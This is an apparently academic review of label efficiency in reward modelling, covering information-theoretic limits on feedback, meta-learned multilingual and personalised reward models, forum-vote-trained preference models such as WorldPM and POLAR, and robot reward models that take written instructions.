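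When answers can be wrong, they have to reveal the mistakes as well as the task. If at most one of *K* answers is wrong, each task can produce *K* + 1 patterns of answers, one without a mistake and one for each possible position of the mistake. The patterns for different tasks must not overlap, so 1,024(*K* + 1) can't exceed 2ᴷ. With 13 answers, the tasks would need 14,336 patterns, but only 8,192 exist. With 14, they need 15,360 of the 16,384 available. One possible mistake therefore raises the minimum from 10 answers to 14, two raise it to 18, and three raise it to 21.

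People don't usually make a fixed number of mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, information theory limits what it can convey to

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The table shows what this means for 1,024 tasks. The second row uses the error rate from the human test of ANOLE.

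| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed for 1,024 tasks, at least | Tasks that ten answers can tell apart, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 6.2% | 0.66 | about 15 | about 100 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 19 | about 40 |
| 20% | 0.28 | about 36 | about 7 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 84 | about 2 |

At an error rate of 20%, ten answers can reliably separate only about seven tasks, fewer than the 18 candidates in ANOLE's pool. ANOLE did well under these conditions because the benchmarks don't require fine distinctions. For example, a robot that runs 20 degrees off course still earns most of the reward. A person might have to answer several times as many questions for a task like fetching medicine, where choosing the wrong item is a failure.

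### A lower limit for every method

The same counting applies to any way of reusing a reward model. Let *U*ₜ be the agent's uncertainty, in bits, about the goal of task *t* before it asks anything. If *N* goals are equally likely, *U*ₜ is log₂ *N*. It is lower if some goals are more likely than others. Goals that call for the same behaviour count as one. A yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit on average, so identifying the goal takes at least *U*ₜ answers on average, and the expected total satisfies

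$$F(T) \ge U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_T.$$

The total number of answers can grow sublinearly only if the average of these uncertainties falls to zero. A better starting point or better-chosen questions can bring it closer to this limit but never below it.

Richer feedback reduces the number of answers needed per task, but the total still grows with the number of tasks. A ranking of four clips has 24 possible outcomes, so it conveys up to 4.6 bits. A demonstration with 20 moves and four options for each conveys up to 40 bits. If every new task leaves ten bits of uncertainty, the agent might need one demonstration per task instead of ten comparisons.

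Experience can reduce uncertainty by showing which goals are common. Suppose people want one particular task 90% of the time and the other 1,023 equally often. An agent that knows this starts with 1.47 bits of uncertainty instead of 10. It can first ask whether the person wants the usual task, then ask roughly ten more questions only if the answer is no, for an average of about two. To bring the average below one, it must sometimes guess without asking. If it always guesses the usual task, it is wrong 10% of the time.

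But some uncertainty may never go away. A household robot could know its owner's tastes perfectly and still not know whether the next skill the owner wants is ironing shirts or pruning roses. If those are equally likely, the robot needs one bit of information to identify the right one, however many skills it has already learned.

Information from another source can remove that bit before the agent asks a question. In one test of MandRIL, each scene contained three objects from a set of 100, which gives 161,700 possible combinations, or about 17 bits. The agent could see which three were present, so apart from terrain preferences, it only had to learn which one was the goal, which takes 1.6 bits.

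Instructions, though still a form of human input, can do the same for goals that aren't visible in the scene. A few words can pick out one of 1,024 tasks. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a written task description with a few recordings to set the task representation.

The extra source must contain information about what the person wants. Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefO2O, argue that labels from an ordinary vision-language model reflect how plausible a movement looks rather than which behaviour the person prefers.

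### The number of answers per task can rise

If all goals are equally likely, the number of answers needed to identify one grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of goals adds one answer. If the answers are error-free, a thousand goals take about 10, a million about 20 and a billion about 30. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, so identifying a goal within a known family can save many comparisons even when the family is very large.

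However, a lifelong agent may face more possible goals as it learns. Once a robot can handle a knife, its owner might want it to chop onions, carve a roast or peel an apple. If the *t*-th task could be any of *t* equally likely goals, the first thousand tasks need at least 8,500 answers, or 8.5 per task, and the first million need at least 18.5 million, or 18.5 per task. The total then grows slightly faster than the number of tasks.

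## Meta-learned reward models for new languages and new people

An agent may have to use the same skills, such as answering questions or summarising posts, to serve new people, some of whom speak a language for which few comparisons exist. Its reward model then has to predict these people's judgements. Researchers have applied two of the earlier approaches to this problem, MAML and the factorisation of rewards into shared components and individual weights.

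### Treating each language as a task

Most languages have hardly any preference comparisons, while a few widely spoken ones have plenty. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* therefore applies MAML with languages as the tasks instead of robot skills. It has two versions: MAML-RLHF meta-trains a reward model, and MAML-DPO meta-trains the language model itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because it treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as that response's reward, and fits the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

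The comparisons came from Okapi, a dataset with about 42,000 comparisons for each of more than 26 languages. The researchers meta-trained on four Romance languages at a time, using 16,000 comparisons per language for the reward model and 12,000 per language for DPO. The shared part, *S*, is therefore 64,000 comparisons for the reward model and 48,000 for DPO. The researchers then adapted the meta-trained model to a language outside the four by ordinary gradient descent on 100 comparisons.

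They tested Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion. Gemma was paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. A separate reward model, trained on the full dataset, compared each adapted model's responses to 1,000 prompts with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50% means that training did not improve the responses. The table shows Gemma's win rates after reinforcement learning with each adapted reward model.

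| New language, 100 comparisons | Meta-trained start | Pooled training first | New language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Catalan | 63.3% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Romanian | 85.2% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| Arabic | 76.9% | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Slovak | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |

Pooled training uses the same multilingual data as MAML but leaves out the inner step, so the first two columns differ only in whether the model was trained to adapt. The paper's reported gain of up to 33.4 percentage points matches the Indonesian row, where ordinary training on 100 comparisons did slightly worse than no training. In French and Catalan, nearly all of the gain came from training on other languages, and pooled training gained almost as much from this as MAML did.

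MAML-DPO showed a similar pattern on the small model. It beat pooled training by 8 to 21 points in five languages outside the Romance family, but by less than a point in French and Catalan. On the larger model, MAML-DPO beat training on the new language alone by 5 to 8 points in French, Catalan and Romanian, and beat pooled training by 1 to 5.

Some of these gains may have little to do with preferences. When the researchers asked the untrained small model in Romanian for three marketing strategies, it replied in English. The model adapted from the meta-trained starting point replied mostly in Romanian, with malformed phrases, and suggested newsletters. A model can win often against an opponent that answers in the wrong language, even if it has learned little about what Romanian speakers like.

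Besides the 100 comparisons, MAML-RLHF uses at least 100 example answers in the new language. For the larger model, the researchers also used further comparisons in that language to decide when to stop DPO training. The policy and the reward model both benefit from meta-training on other languages. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the reward model, although the meta-trained reward models did predict held-out comparisons in Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian more accurately than ordinary ones.

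### How many labels the starting point replaces

With the small model and DPO, 100 comparisons from a meta-trained starting point gave better results in French, Catalan and Romanian than 40,000 comparisons without it. This 400-fold difference is not a reliable measure of how much meta-training reduces the need for data, because the baseline made poor use of its comparisons. Its French win rate fell from 56.2% with 4,000 comparisons to 54.0% with 40,000, so something other than a shortage of labels was probably limiting its performance.

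The estimated benefit is smaller for the larger model. With a meta-trained start and 100 comparisons, it reached 59.9% in French, 55.9% in Catalan and 62.8% in Romanian. Ordinary DPO with 8,000 comparisons reached 64.9%, 59.5% and 59.1%. The meta-trained start therefore helped more than the extra 7,900 comparisons did in Romanian, but less in French and Catalan.

On the larger model, MAML-DPO's advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. With 8,000 comparisons, it still led in all three languages, though by only a quarter of a point over ordinary DPO in French. With 40,000, pooled training beat it by 2 to 3 points in every language, and in Catalan MAML-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. The researchers expected this, because by then the new language has more data than meta-training used for any one language. On the small model, MAML-DPO still led ordinary DPO by 12 to 21 points with 40,000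 comparisons, and MAML-RLHF led ordinary RLHF by 6 to 11, although pooled training did better than MAML-RLHF in French.

The choice of meta-training languages mattered surprisingly little. The researchers adapted the larger model to French after meta-training on three groups of four languages: Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; and Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The margins of error overlapped, though the group with Vietnamese had the highest average. Cutting the Romance group from four languages to two lowered the win rate only slightly.

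That last result is relevant to how total feedback grows, because the researchers varied the number of earlier tasks, which Hejna and Sadigh did not. Doubling that number from two languages to four helped only a little. But the researchers kept the number of French comparisons at 100 and measured the win rate, so the result doesn't show how many comparisons the two extra languages would save. Two data points are also too few to tell whether the benefit is levelling off or rising slowly.

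### When a meta-trained start is provably better

The convergence theorem for the reward model covers a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It makes two main assumptions:

- **Coverage.** In every language, the compared responses must differ in every direction of the feature space by at least a minimum amount on average. Otherwise the comparisons leave some weights undetermined.
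- **Task variance.** Each language pulls the weights in its own direction during training. The average squared distance between these pulls and their mean must be at most σ².

If both hold, and training uses enough steps and a large enough batch of tasks, the starting weights it finds are within an expected distance of 2ασ/*m* of the best possible ones. Here α is the size of MAML's inner step, and *m* measures how sharply the training objective curves around its minimum. The guarantee is stronger when the languages are alike and when their comparisons cover the features well.

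How much the best start helps is a separate question, which the paper answers only for MAML-DPO. Let *R* be the loss that preference training could still remove after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers in the new language, and let μ be the minimum curvature of each language's loss. For a small enough inner step, the theorem puts the number of training steps saved, compared with using the new language alone, at no less than

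$$\frac{1}{2\eta\mu}\,\ln\frac{R\mu}{2\sigma^2},$$

where η is the step size during adaptation. The saving is positive only if *R*μ is greater than 2σ², which means that the languages must differ little compared with how much the model still has to learn. With *R* = 0.2, μ = 0.1, η = 1 and σ² = 0.001, the formula gives about 12 steps. If the languages vary ten times as much, it gives none.

Pooled training gives essentially the same saving as MAML over training on the new language alone. Pooling favours languages whose loss has the sharpest curvature. To beat it, MAML needs a small inner step, and its correction has to move the starting weights back towards the plain average of the languages' individual best weights. The researchers expect that the correction usually does this, but they don't prove it. MAML's advantage is also proportional to the size of the inner step, so it vanishes as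 the step gets smaller.

Both proofs compare upper limits on the number of training steps, not the actual number of steps. More importantly, they don't show that meta-training reduces the number of labeled comparisons needed. With *n* comparisons in the new language, an error of order 1/*n* remains however long training runs, and the paper notes that this error is the same with or without meta-training. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the hundredth language to need fewer comparisons than the fifth.

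### Reward models for individual people

A person rarely answers thousands of questions, so a reward model for one person has to rely on other people's answers. Four recent methods apply ELIRL's factorisation to people instead of tasks.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing general reward model and trains a single new layer that outputs several component rewards instead of one reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains the whole network to produce the components. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which adds a way to choose the questions for a new person. All three adapt to a new person by fitting only the weights on the components, which is a small and well-understood problem once the components are fixed.

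Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to this scheme in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. It meta-trains the components and a shared set of starting weights, adapting to each person with one gradient step. It gives more influence to people whose answers remain hard to predict after that step.

| Work | Components | Comparisons from each new person | Result for new people |
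|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 2 to 50, chosen by validation | about 4 (PRISM) | 71.0% correct |
| | | 50 (Reddit summaries) | 66.2% to 66.7% correct |
| | | 9 (simulated people) | 93.3% to 96.1% correct |
| Barreto and colleagues | 32 | 10 (simulated people) | about 70% correct |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | about 6 on PRISM | 15 (volunteers) | 67% win rate over GPT-4o |
| Cai and colleagues | 2 | about 3 conversations (PRISM) | 65.2% correct |
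| | | 50 (Reddit summaries) | 69.6% to 69.8% correct |

In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. The Reddit data comes from 40 annotators who chose between summaries of posts.

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted 71.0% of new people's choices on PRISM, but it predicted only 63.1% when Cai and colleagues reran it. That was slightly worse than a single reward model for everyone, which reached 64.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two LoRe results, because both groups split PRISM users in half and repeated the test 20 times. This gap of about 8 points is much larger than the one point by which Meta Reward Modeling beats the single model, so it is too early to rank the methods by accuracy.

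Meta-learning itself seems to help. In a version built on an older base model, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when Cai and colleagues trained each person's weights without meta-learning. Replacing the components with a single network lowered accuracy to 63.8%.

### About six components, and well-chosen questions

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of components while keeping the number of answers from each new PRISM user fixed at 40. Adding components beyond about six brought little improvement. More components can describe finer differences between people, but each adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 answers. A standard decomposition of the training answers also showed a bend at around six, which suggests that the limit came partly from the data and not only from the number of answers per user.

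Most of the judgements in that test came from a language model. PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of responses, but PRISM was collected in a way that avoids such overlap, so the researchers had the model play the users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. The six components may therefore describe the variety in a language model's imitations of people, which could be narrower than the variety among the people themselves.

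The useful number of components differed in other tests. Cai and colleagues found a slight gain from using two components instead of one, and almost none from adding more. Barreto and colleagues got their most robust results with 32 or more, but they had built their simulated people from 13 likes and dislikes, such as whether a person likes long responses or adverbs. The useful number seems to depend heavily on who the people are and how much feedback each of them gives.

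PReF also chooses which comparison to ask about next. It tracks how uncertain each combination of weights still is, then generates two responses that differ most along the least certain one. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. In another test, responses that followed PRISM participants' own written instructions beat unpersonalised responses 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. In both tests, language models again stood in for the users.

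In one test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons and then judged 15 more pairs. They preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The components were learned entirely from simulated users, each with two of 14 possible traits, such as a preference for long or short responses, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. The volunteers' preferences may have been mostly about style, though, which is easier to simulate than views on a political or moral question.

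### More people or more answers from each

Collecting the shared labels involves a choice between asking a few people many questions and asking many people a few. Suppose *m* raters each label *n* examples. Barreto and colleagues prove that, for a given reward model, the gap between its average loss on these labels and its true average loss over the population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

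$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

*V*within is how much the loss varies from one answer to the next for the same person, and *V*between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only *V*within is divided by *n*, so more answers from the same raters can't remove the error that comes from having asked only those raters. With more raters, the bound falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√*m*, even if each gives a single answer.

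Suppose the within-person variance is 0.04, the between-person variance is 0.01, and losses are scaled between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.047 if 100 people give ten answers each. More answers from the same 100 people could lower it only to 0.042. If 1,000 people give one answer each, the total is still 1,000 answers, but the bound is 0.020.

For a fixed number of labels, one answer per rater gives the tightest bound. This is useful advice for estimating how well a model serves a population, but it is harder to follow when training components, because they have to be learned together with each person's weights, and a single answer reveals very little about those weights. When the proof also covers adaptation, it assumes that every rater supplies the examples needed to fit their weights, so each rater must give at least one answer plus perhaps 10 to 30 more.

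Each label must also identify the rater who gave it. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on answers from many simulated raters without identifying who gave each answer, then refitted its last layer to each new person. The adapted model did no better than the unadapted one. Old collections of comparisons that don't identify the rater, however large, may therefore be of little use for learning how people differ.

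### How much preference is common

If everyone wanted the same thing, a model with personal weights would need more labels than a single reward model to learn the same preferences. But when people disagree, no single model can satisfy them all. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% dissatisfied.

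The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how much of what the models learn is shared across people. Guessing is right half the time, so only accuracy above 50% reflects learning. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues reached 64.2% with one model for everyone and 65.2% with personal weights, so the single model accounts for 14.2 of the 15.2 points above 50%, or 93%. On the Reddit summaries it accounts for a little over 90%. Bose and colleagues report 61.0% and 71.0% for PRISM, which would make the shared part only 52%.

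Even by the lower estimate, about half of what these models can predict about a new person requires no labels from that person. But the calculation measures what the methods learned, not how much people have in common. Three or four comparisons can reveal only a small part of how someone differs from everyone else, so the share that depends on a person's own labels might well grow with more answers per person.

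Averages also hide how poorly the common preference predicts some people's choices. For the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9% of the time, which is below chance. Some of that is bad luck, since each user had only about three conversations in the test and this group was picked for its low scores. But some of these users may want the opposite of what most people want, and they would need more labels than average.

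Reward models trained for different purposes also tend to agree. In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten public reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. The models agreed so often that the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, personal weights fitted to 50 examples matched or beat a single model in most cases. This shows that personalisation can help where people disagree, but the filtering removed the pairs where it would have helped least.

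### When skills and people both multiply

A reward model for *P* people and *T* skills could need labels for every combination. If each person gives *a* comparisons for each skill, the total is

$$S + aTP.$$

If a million people each made PReF's 15 comparisons for each of 1,000 skills, they would make 15 billion comparisons in total. Each person would make 15,000, which would take about 42 hours at ten seconds per comparison.

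The total is far smaller if a person's weights carry over from one skill to another. Each person then gives *c* comparisons once, each skill needs *b* comparisons once from anyone, and the total is

$$S + bT + cP.$$

If *b* and *c* are both 15, the same million people and 1,000 skills need about 15 million comparisons beyond *S*, a thousandth as many. Each person spends two and a half minutes making comparisons.

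The second formula requires people's preferences to be consistent across skills. Someone who likes short answers about the weather may want every detail of a recipe, and a taste for politeness in conversation is a poor guide to how that person wants a robot to fold shirts. Bose et al. and Cai et al. test conversations and summaries separately, with different people, so their results can't show whether weights learned from one would predict choices in the other. A direct test would have the same people judge several skills. It would then fit each person's weights on some of the skills and measure how many extra comparisons the others need.

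The number of languages also multiplies the total, but there are only about 7,000. At 100 comparisons per language, covering them all would take 700,000 comparisons for one skill, and 700 million for 1,000 skills if nothing carried over between skills.

A household robot serves a nearly fixed number of people. Learning the tastes of a family of four takes 60 comparisons once if the weights carry over between skills, and another 60 for every new skill if they don't. Even if the weights carry over, the *bT* comparisons that define the skills still grow linearly with the number of skills.

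## General preference models trained on millions of text comparisons

Early reward models for text each served a narrow purpose, such as scoring summaries or judging whether a reply was harmful. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a later shift towards general reward models, which developers train once and apply to many tasks. Training such a model takes far more comparisons than any project could afford to commission. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, drew their comparisons from public forums, where people had already voted on millions of answers.

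### From forum votes to 15 million comparisons

On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by its upvotes minus its downvotes and counted acceptance as one more upvote. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. In one example, a web developer wants freelance work without learning any server programming. An answer with 11 upvotes, which warns that this will be difficult, is preferred to one with 8 that suggests building a portfolio. Most questions had only one answer and many answers had no votes, so much of the site was unusable. The rest produced about 15 million pairs.

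The researchers chose StackExchange after training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a benchmark of everyday requests, the StackExchange model picked the better answer 76.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 75.0%. Votes on mathematical answers evidently help a model judge answers to very different questions, and a lifelong agent needs this kind of transfer.

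Forum votes also look noisy, so Wang and colleagues tried removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. A model trained only on some of the removed pairs was right just 15.8% of the time on RewardBench, another benchmark, so it had learned nearly the reverse of the usual preferences. The researchers concluded that the removed votes expressed real preferences and kept them. The result doesn't prove this, because pairs selected for contradicting a good reward model would teach reversed preferences even if the votes were random.

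### Three different responses to scale

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, showing each model every pair once. They measured the comparison loss on 12 test sets from outside the forum. Where more data helped, the loss followed a power law,

$$\text{loss} = a\,D^{-b},$$

where *D* is the number of training pairs and *a* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of the data then lowers the loss by the same percentage. The improvement is predictable but increasingly expensive, since the last doubling, from 7.5 to 15 million pairs, takes as many pairs as all the earlier ones together.

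**Deceptive answers.** Three test sets pair a sound answer with one that reads well but contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. The loss fell as a power law on all three at every model size. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' familiar tendency to favor polished but wrong answers may come from too little training data.

**Objective quality.** Six test sets cover programming, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, where an answer key or a program can check the answers. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a programming test and on instruction following, but got worse on some harder tests, including graduate-level science. The largest model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this an emergent ability, though three model sizes are too few to show how suddenly it appears.

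The last three test sets measure subjective preferences. One contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Another, HelpSteer2, contains judgements by trained annotators. The third contains GPT-4's judgements of which answer is more helpful. The loss on these sets soon levelled off or even rose as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

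### Does style explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Longer answers tend to win on the forum, and the models exaggerate this tendency at first. Early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, it relied less on length and improved on the pairs with shorter winners. A judge who likes long answers full of headings and lists would therefore agree with it less as training continued.

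To test this, the researchers predicted each human choice from the model's scores together with the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If style were the whole explanation, the loss should fall with more data after this correction. The correction put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgements, but more training data still brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The style explanation fits HelpSteer2 least well, because the correction barely changed the results there, so length and formatting can't be what limited the model.

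Overconfidence is another possible cause. Suppose 65% of people prefer answer A. A model that predicts 73% has an average loss of 0.66, and one that predicts 90% has a loss of 0.87, although both choose A. The loss can therefore rise without any change in the model's choices. However, the researchers' correction also rescales the scores, which should remove most of this effect, and the trend still did not appear.

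Another of their experiments suggests that the results depend on the judge's instructions. They generated 256 answers to each question, let WorldPM pick the best, and had a language model judge the result. On the Arena Hard benchmark, where the judge is told to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, the large model's choices kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, they peaked at 0.6 million. The two benchmarks also use different questions, but it seems that "subjective" quality can improve with scale when the judge has a stated standard that matches what the forum's users reward.

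### Fine-tuning with 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons

Wang and colleagues next tested WorldPM as a starting point for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned both WorldPM and ordinary language models on three existing datasets and compared the results. HelpSteer2 supplied about 7,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback about 100,000 and a collection from the RLHFlow project about 800,000. Each cell in the table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's average style-corrected accuracy, first without WorldPM and then with it. The table leaves out one chat test on which every version scored above 96%.

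| Type of test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective quality (8 tests) | 69.7% → 74.9% | 72.2% → 75.5% | 78.1% → 79.0% |
| Deceptive answers (3 tests) | 83.0% → 86.4% | 84.0% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 85.5% |
| Subjective preferences (2 tests) | 71.3% → 72.6% | 72.5% → 74.3% | 73.7% → 74.9% |
| Safety (4 tests) | 89.2% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 89.6% | 87.0% → 86.6% |

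WorldPM adds 5.2 percentage points on objective quality with the smallest dataset and less than one with the largest. It adds only one to two points on subjective preferences, but that gain doesn't shrink as much as the dataset grows. Training on forum votes therefore did help the model judge subjective preferences, even though its loss on those tests had stopped falling. In Alibaba's internal training, starting the reward model from WorldPM also raised language models' scores from 56.6 to 64.5 on programming and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing.

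Adding more forum pairs had diminishing returns here too. Much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million pairs, and after that only scores on the objective tests improved steadily.

### How many task labels does it save?

The published results allow only a rough estimate of how many comparisons WorldPM can replace. With WorldPM, 7,000 comparisons gave better results than 100,000 without it on all eight objective tests and all three tests of deceptive answers, but they beat 800,000 on only one of the objective tests. If the datasets differed only in size, WorldPM would therefore replace at least 93,000 comparisons on the objective tests, and fewer than 793,000 on most of them. On the two subjective tests, 7,000 comparisons with WorldPM did better than 100,000 without it on Chatbot Arena but worse on GPT-4's judgements.

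The datasets also differ in how they were labelled. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists UltraFeedback among the datasets with automatic labels, so most of the 93,000 saved comparisons are not human ones. The RLHFlow collection's published name includes "80K", a tenth of the size that Wang and colleagues give. When the Skywork team trained the same reward model on each dataset separately, the average scores were 68.8 for UltraFeedback, 68.9 for the RLHFlow collection and 63.6 for HelpSteer2. Combining all the public datasets they tested gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset.

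Properly measuring how many comparisons WorldPM saves would require fine-tuning with and without it on increasing portions of one dataset, then counting how many comparisons each version needs to reach the same accuracy. The result would still apply only to general text preferences, not to a newly learned skill.

### Fewer human labels, checked more carefully

The Skywork team started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public collections. Language models had written at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs and had supplied many of the labels. The team kept 26 million pairs after a two-stage selection.

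In the first stage, people checked pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled similar pairs, using up to eight of the human decisions as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

The team reports that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, it would have verified only 80,000 to 120,000 in about nine months. The pool also contained human labels from earlier projects, but these all went into the first stage, which used fewer than a million pairs.

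This small human share made a large difference. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs hardly improved the reward model. After eight rounds of selection without human guidance, the model scored 74 to 75 on the benchmark, compared with 83 for the version with human guidance. Human judgements raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and language models.

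The finished 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 81.2% of a private set of held-out comparisons, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. It correctly predicted 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena choices, while the best fine-tuned version of WorldPM reached 68.3% without style correction. Larger datasets can therefore improve predictions of subjective choices if people check enough of the labels. But the Skywork annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and followed written criteria instead of their own taste, which the team acknowledges may miss minority preferences. The model was also weaker on hard programming comparisons, scoring 78.6% against 100% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

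### Pretraining a reward model without preferences

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, which postpones human judgement until after pretraining. During pretraining, the reward model sees one text from a language model and learns to score another text from the same model higher than one from a different model, so nobody has to say which text is better. The researchers collected 3.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from 184 language models and training checkpoints.

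People then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. From these rankings, the reward model learned to score an answer by how closely it matches a good reference answer in the ways people care about. The version with 1.8 billion parameters predicted preferences correctly 74.0% of the time with this training and 66.3% without it.

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on RMB and on new questions from real users. They gave the reward model the top-ranked answer as a reference and asked it to choose between the second- and third-ranked ones. The version with 7 billion parameters was right on 81.0% of science and technology questions and 85.5% of creative writing, while the best earlier models scored 54.8% and 57.9%. The earlier models could also use the reference, but they had not been trained to. Llama 3.1's average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3% when POLAR served as its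 reward model.

Dou and colleagues also needed a reference answer for each of the 1.25 million prompts they used for reinforcement learning, and had strong language models write these answers. This takes no human labels, but the policy then learns to resemble those models. A reference works well when there is one right answer, but poorly when many different answers would please people. In one example, the task is to summarise the novel *Dune* in a short, witty sentence. A copy of the reference scores 0.5. A different joke that is just as suitable scores −6.9, only slightly above the −7.7 for a near-copy that replaces the sandworms with dark wizards.

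POLAR's pretraining loss also follows a power law and is proportional to *C*^(−0.0342), where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 7.6%. But the loss measures how well the model tells language models apart, so the law doesn't predict how many human rankings a larger version would need.

### Where forum votes belong in the label total

In terms of *F*(*T*), a general reward model moves most of the labels into the shared part, *S*. If every WorldPM pair counts as one human comparison, *S* is 15 million. Suppose that each new task then needs 7,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, as the more favourable results suggest. The total is

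$$F(T) = 15{,}000{,}000 + 7{,}000\,T,$$

which is lower than 100,000*T* from the 162nd task onward. If forum votes count as free, the model saves labels from the first task. In both cases the total grows linearly.

Votes are human labels, and a single pair of answers can have many of them. The two answers to the web developer had at least 19 between them. But the voters were rating answers for other readers, and nobody had to pay them or ask them for labels to train a reward model. It makes sense to include such found labels in *S* but record them separately from commissioned ones, because a developer with a limited annotation budget can use millions of them.

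A developer can't order more public votes for a new skill. Programmers vote on each other's code in public, but few people vote on how a robot folds shirts. A vote may also measure something other than what the task requires. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains on Reddit votes for human-written stories and describes the votes as implicit preferences, distinct from direct comparisons by raters. A story's vote total may depend partly on how many people saw it.

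Some researchers avoid even found labels. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model by treating the real continuation of a web page as better than continuations taken from other pages. The same method extends to images, with altered captions as the worse examples. This could reduce the human labels in *S* to zero, but the choice of pairs then determines which reward the model learns, and someone still has to check that this reward is the right one.

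How much human labelling a new task needs depends largely on whether it has an agreed standard, because one answer key can settle many comparisons. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that general reward models did poorly on legal judgements, so it introduced about 39,000 training pairs for the field. About 33,000 of them came from judicial examination questions with authoritative answers, so experts did not have to compare every pair. At that rate, a thousand specialised fields would need 39 million pairs, more than twice as many as WorldPM used, and people would have to label the pairs in fields without an answer key.

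## Robot reward models that take the task in words

There are few human comparisons of robot behavior, but laboratories have published about a million recordings of robots at work, each with a short written instruction. Researchers use these recordings to train reward models that take a video and an instruction and predict how well the robot did what the instruction asked. If such a model also works for instructions that weren't in its training data, people can specify a new skill in one sentence, without making any comparisons. The sentence tells the agent the goal, which would otherwise take a series of yes-or-no answers to identify.

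These reward models usually start from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. It has already learned from the web what drawers and towels look like, so the simplest method is to show it a robot video and ask whether the robot completed the task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. The rewards hardly agreed with the correct ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The rank correlation was 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

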